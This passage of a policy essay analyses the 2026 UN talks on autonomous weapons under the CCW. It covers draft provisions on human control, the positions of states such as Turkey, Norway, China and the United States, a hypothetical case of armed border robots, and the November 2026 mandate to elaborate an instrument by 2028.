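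Those paragraphs mattered more than the order of the words. During the week, in den Bosch proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", "provided they determine" from an attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the law. Pakistan objected that a commander could satisfy the paragraph by making an honest assessment beforehand, even if he could not restrain the weapon afterwards. It distinguished taking care, which is a standard of conduct, from having the capacity to act. Israel had the opposite objection, that the sentence might require a human decision about each use.

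Ireland suggested that people should also remain able to act on their judgement while the system operates. Singapore replied that this was impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that nobody was asking for constant direct control, but that when changed circumstances mean the law requires a new judgement, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point.

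Norway's answer is a good one for a border, because if civilians walk into a zone where a robot is allowed to fire, someone has to be able to stop it at that moment. Singapore's example shows that this may be impossible when the targets are missiles, but it does not show the same for people on foot.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the meeting that prepared for the November conference, records In den Bosch's later summary of what the group had adopted. The adopted report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict, and it specifies how people exercise them and which measures are relevant.

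These measures are the most practical part. They are paragraph 36 in both the July draft and Turkey's statement on the last day, though deletions and insertions changed the numbering in between. One measure, highlighted by Human Rights Watch (2026), requires oversight by a "responsible chain of command" so that a human can assess whether an attack is legal. Another concerns limits on the types of target and on how long, how widely and on what scale the weapon operates. A third, judging by comments from Israel and Turkey, concerns changes that a system makes to its own mission without human authorisation.

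States did not agree on whether they must take all these measures. The ICRC argued that each is a minimum requirement, though the details will vary. Canada and Israel regarded the list as a set of tools from which a state may choose, and Israel said that South Korea and the United States shared this view. Norway praised the chair's draft for calling the measures neither mandatory nor optional, but that wording leaves it unclear whether a border force must take any particular measure.

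### What fell out of the drafts

Several firmer provisions disappeared between December and September.

| Subject | Earlier draft | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The December draft allowed attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars | The limit was missing from the July draft, and the ICRC asked for it back |
| Making and selling | The December draft told states not to make, acquire or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law, with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September |
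| Number of attacks | An earlier version named the number of engagements as something to limit | The chair's proposals in the last week mentioned only the "scale" of the operation |

The ICRC illustrated the limit on targets with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon that has learned to attack the bus may strike it after it has become civilian again, whereas a tank remains a military target. On a border, the same could happen to a farmhouse that soldiers used the night before.

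According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, In den Bosch said he dropped the paragraph on making and selling weapons because neither wording worked. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. It was a real loss for regulating border weapons, since companies export sentry guns to countries that may use them differently from the army they were designed for.

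The measures for a weapon's whole life fared better. The July draft called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for functions that identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. It also called for people to be able to trace and explain what a system did. Some states objected that these terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war, so in den Bosch added explanations. He also replaced a duty to ensure that people understand the system with a duty to ensure that it *can* be understood, because understanding is hard to guarantee.

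That is a fair point about human minds, but it weakens the protection. A manual that explains why a robot mistakes walking sticks for rifles makes the robot understandable, yet it doesn't help a supervisor who has never read it.

### The case for a treaty

Austria told the preparatory meeting for the November conference that the September report was well below its hopes, and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted to use the report as the basis for a treaty. It argued that another round of discussion would not settle the disputes the group had just failed to resolve, but that negotiations with a clear goal might. It also argued that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way and so weaken it.

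Brazil had made a similar case in September 2025 on behalf of 42 countries. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a ban, more than 70 countries, 66 of them parties to the CCW, were ready by August 2026 to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Those 66 are just over half of the treaty's members. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the final report did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

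The ICRC wants to go further than the September text and ban any autonomous weapon that targets people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not carry a serious risk of breaking the law. It worries about civilians, and also about soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering, since a machine that attacks them would be giving no quarter. It also expects armed groups and criminals to get hold of these weapons once armies have them. On 3 December, after the conference had ended without a specific ban, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for one.

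This proposal would change armed borders most. An army could still defend itself automatically against drones, missiles and tanks, but a person would have to decide on every attack against a human being. A country that fears a mass infantry assault would respond to one more slowly. In return, governments would get a rule that is much easier to apply than "control and human judgement", because an inspector would only have to find out whether the weapon can pick people as targets by itself.

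### The case against new rules

Russia argued at the same preparatory meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further bans. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. Russia also called human control important for obeying the law, but wants each state to choose the form that control takes.

A method of human control that suits a naval gun may be useless for a swarm of drones, and existing law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. But if each state chooses its own method and keeps it secret, its neighbours cannot verify that humans are in control, and that uncertainty is itself dangerous at a tense border.

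Turkey joined the consensus on 4 September but qualified its acceptance. It reads "must" in the report as referring to duties each state already has. It holds that the passages on control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase. It also holds that a system may perform functions by itself, including navigation and self-protection, within limits a person authorised earlier. Turkey added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

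The first half of this position is less extreme than it sounds, because Norway and the ICRC also accept that the law does not require constant direct control. The disagreement is over what must remain possible after the weapon is activated. "Protecting itself" could also cover very different actions. Few would object to a border robot driving away or jamming a hostile drone, but one that shoots anyone who tries to disable it would be harder to accept.

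Israel's delegate likewise maintained that existing law is sufficient. In Israel's view, the law requires a result, a lawful attack, and the new text should not prescribe the decisions an army makes to achieve it. Israel also objected to making every change in a system depend on a human, since an update within preset legal and technical limits may be lawful. A ban on unauthorised changes would still seem wise for an armed robot on patrol, because the people who planned its mission can hardly foresee the effects once the robot has altered it.

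The United States has long preferred the word "judgment" to "control". The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (cited in Sari 2026, a working paper on target selection). This wording allows for the different amounts of human involvement that a missile interceptor and a patrol robot need, and it also lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate.

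*Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at West Point, reports that in March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The delegation argued that existing law does not require the stricter standards and that they could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons. It still let the September report pass with "control" in it. By then the text referred to the international law applicable in armed conflict, close to wording the United States had proposed that week.

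"Care" is a weak substitute for control. The supervisor of a border gun may act in good faith, and be as careful as ten seconds allow, and still have no real influence on whom it shoots.

China has supported human control in general but has very narrowly defined the weapons it would ban. In papers to the expert group in 2018 and 2022, it listed five features: the weapon is lethal, no human intervenes during the whole task, nobody can terminate it, its effects are indiscriminate, and it can evolve by learning beyond what people expect. The best argument for this list is that the great powers might agree to ban such a weapon, though hardly anyone would want to build one. A border gun with an off switch would escape the ban, even if people were rarely in a position to use it. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* argues that China's approach leaves ample room for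 interpretation.

South Korea, which has the demilitarised zone to defend, was among the states keenest to finish the talks. With a day and a half left, it told the others that they had reached their destination and that it could accept the chair's draft as it stood. But it regarded the measures of control as examples, and European diplomats later told Politico that it had resisted binding rules in November. This position suits an army that plans to replace soldiers with sensors and remote guns. The army loses little by supporting a flexible text, while a ban on targeting people could rule out an option it may want if South Korea is invaded.

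India, which also guards long and disputed borders, has objected mainly to moving the debate outside the CCW. In 2023 it voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons because it thought a parallel process would duplicate the CCW's work.

### Twenty armed robots under the September text

An invented case shows how far apart these readings are. The supervisor described in an earlier section oversees twenty robots and has a stop button, but she gets only 10 seconds' warning for a judgement that takes 15. Suppose her robots now carry machine guns instead of tear gas, and the border has become a front line in an armed conflict. Her commander has marked out a strip of land, set the hours and told the robots to attack armed people inside it.

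Paragraph 25 covers these robots because they choose their own targets within a category. Whether her supervision satisfies the control measures depends on who interprets them.

On Turkey's reading, the system is probably under meaningful human control, because a human authorised the area, the hours and the type of target, and the robots act within those limits. The supervisor adds some control but is arguably not required. Any use of the robots would still have to comply with the existing law on distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

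The ICRC reads the same passages as requiring people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The commander cannot do this in advance, because an armed person in the strip may be an enemy soldier, a farmer with a shotgun or a soldier trying to surrender. Nor can he rely on the supervisor to spare the farmer or the surrendering soldier, because her veto comes five seconds too late.

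| Reading | What it asks for | The twenty robots |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Robots stay within limits that a person authorised beforehand | Probably acceptable |
| Israel | The attacks comply with the law, and planning can be enough to ensure this | Acceptable if the planning really prevents unlawful attacks |
| Norway | People can act on a new judgement when circumstances change | Not acceptable, because the warning is too short |
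| ICRC, on the September text | People can foresee and limit the effects of each attack | Not acceptable where civilians or surrendering soldiers may appear |
| ICRC, with its proposed ban | No autonomous weapon targets people | Forbidden, even with a perfect supervisor |
| China's list of features | No lethal weapon that, among other things, nobody can terminate | Outside the ban, because of the stop button |

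The ICRC's reading does not always require a supervisor. If the robots attacked only tanks, in a strip where nothing else looked like a tank, the commander might be able to foresee the effects well enough without one. Adding a second supervisor would not necessarily satisfy the ICRC unless the two could stop a wrong attack.

The measures states discussed set no maximum number of robots per person and no minimum time for a decision, so a government could put one person in charge of two hundred robots and still argue that it had followed every measure. The ICRC pointed out that the measures contain no precise thresholds, and gave this as a reason for states not to weaken them further.

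The reference to the number of engagements would have helped here. Norway and Nigeria wanted it restored, and Norway explained that a weapon could stop after a certain number of attacks until a person authorised more. If each robot were limited to one attack, a fault in the shared software could cause at most twenty attacks before someone had to authorise more, and a limit of one for the whole fleet would reduce that to one. Such a limit works even when the supervisor is distracted, but it doesn't protect the first victim, and an enemy could use it up with decoys.

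### Two more years

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the September report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to start negotiating rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so, and in August he and the ICRC had jointly appealed to states to use the conference to start negotiations.

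Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other states continued talks informally to get around the veto. The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

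Some governments sought a compromise. France suggested a document with some binding parts and some voluntary ones. Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. France's idea could suit armed borders fairly well, because states might accept a binding rule that a person must be able to stop an attack on people, and leave technical details such as test methods to guidelines that are easier to update.

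Early on 21 November, negotiators announced a deal. The parties will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under the law of war, and their experts are due to present the results in 2028. The decision does not mention a binding instrument. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

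Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the result a significant achievement but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The mandate's verb, "elaborate", is consistent with either view. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which became a binding treaty. But that committee's task was to draft a convention from the start, whereas the CCW's parties have agreed only on an instrument, which need not be binding. With a report due in 2028, the parties will have to settle most of the substance at their 2027 meetings, and any one of them can still block a binding result.

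The General Assembly offers another route, because it can decide by majority. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with Belarus, India, Mali and Russia against. A second, a year later, passed by 166 votes to 3 and called for consultations in New York. The United States supported both, but voted against the resolution of December 2025, which also passed easily. These resolutions do not bind states. Voting for more talks also commits a state to much less than promising to give up a weapon, so fewer states support a treaty than voted for the resolutions.

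A majority in the Assembly could still launch treaty negotiations, as one did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Russia, Israel and the two Koreas might likewise stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, which would then not cover many of the borders where armies are most likely to use them. The treaty could still affect those borders if it banned transfers. Companies in the countries that joined could then no longer sell sensors, software or gun mounts for weapons that select human targets by themselves, and armies that wanted such weapons would have to get the parts elsewhere or build them.
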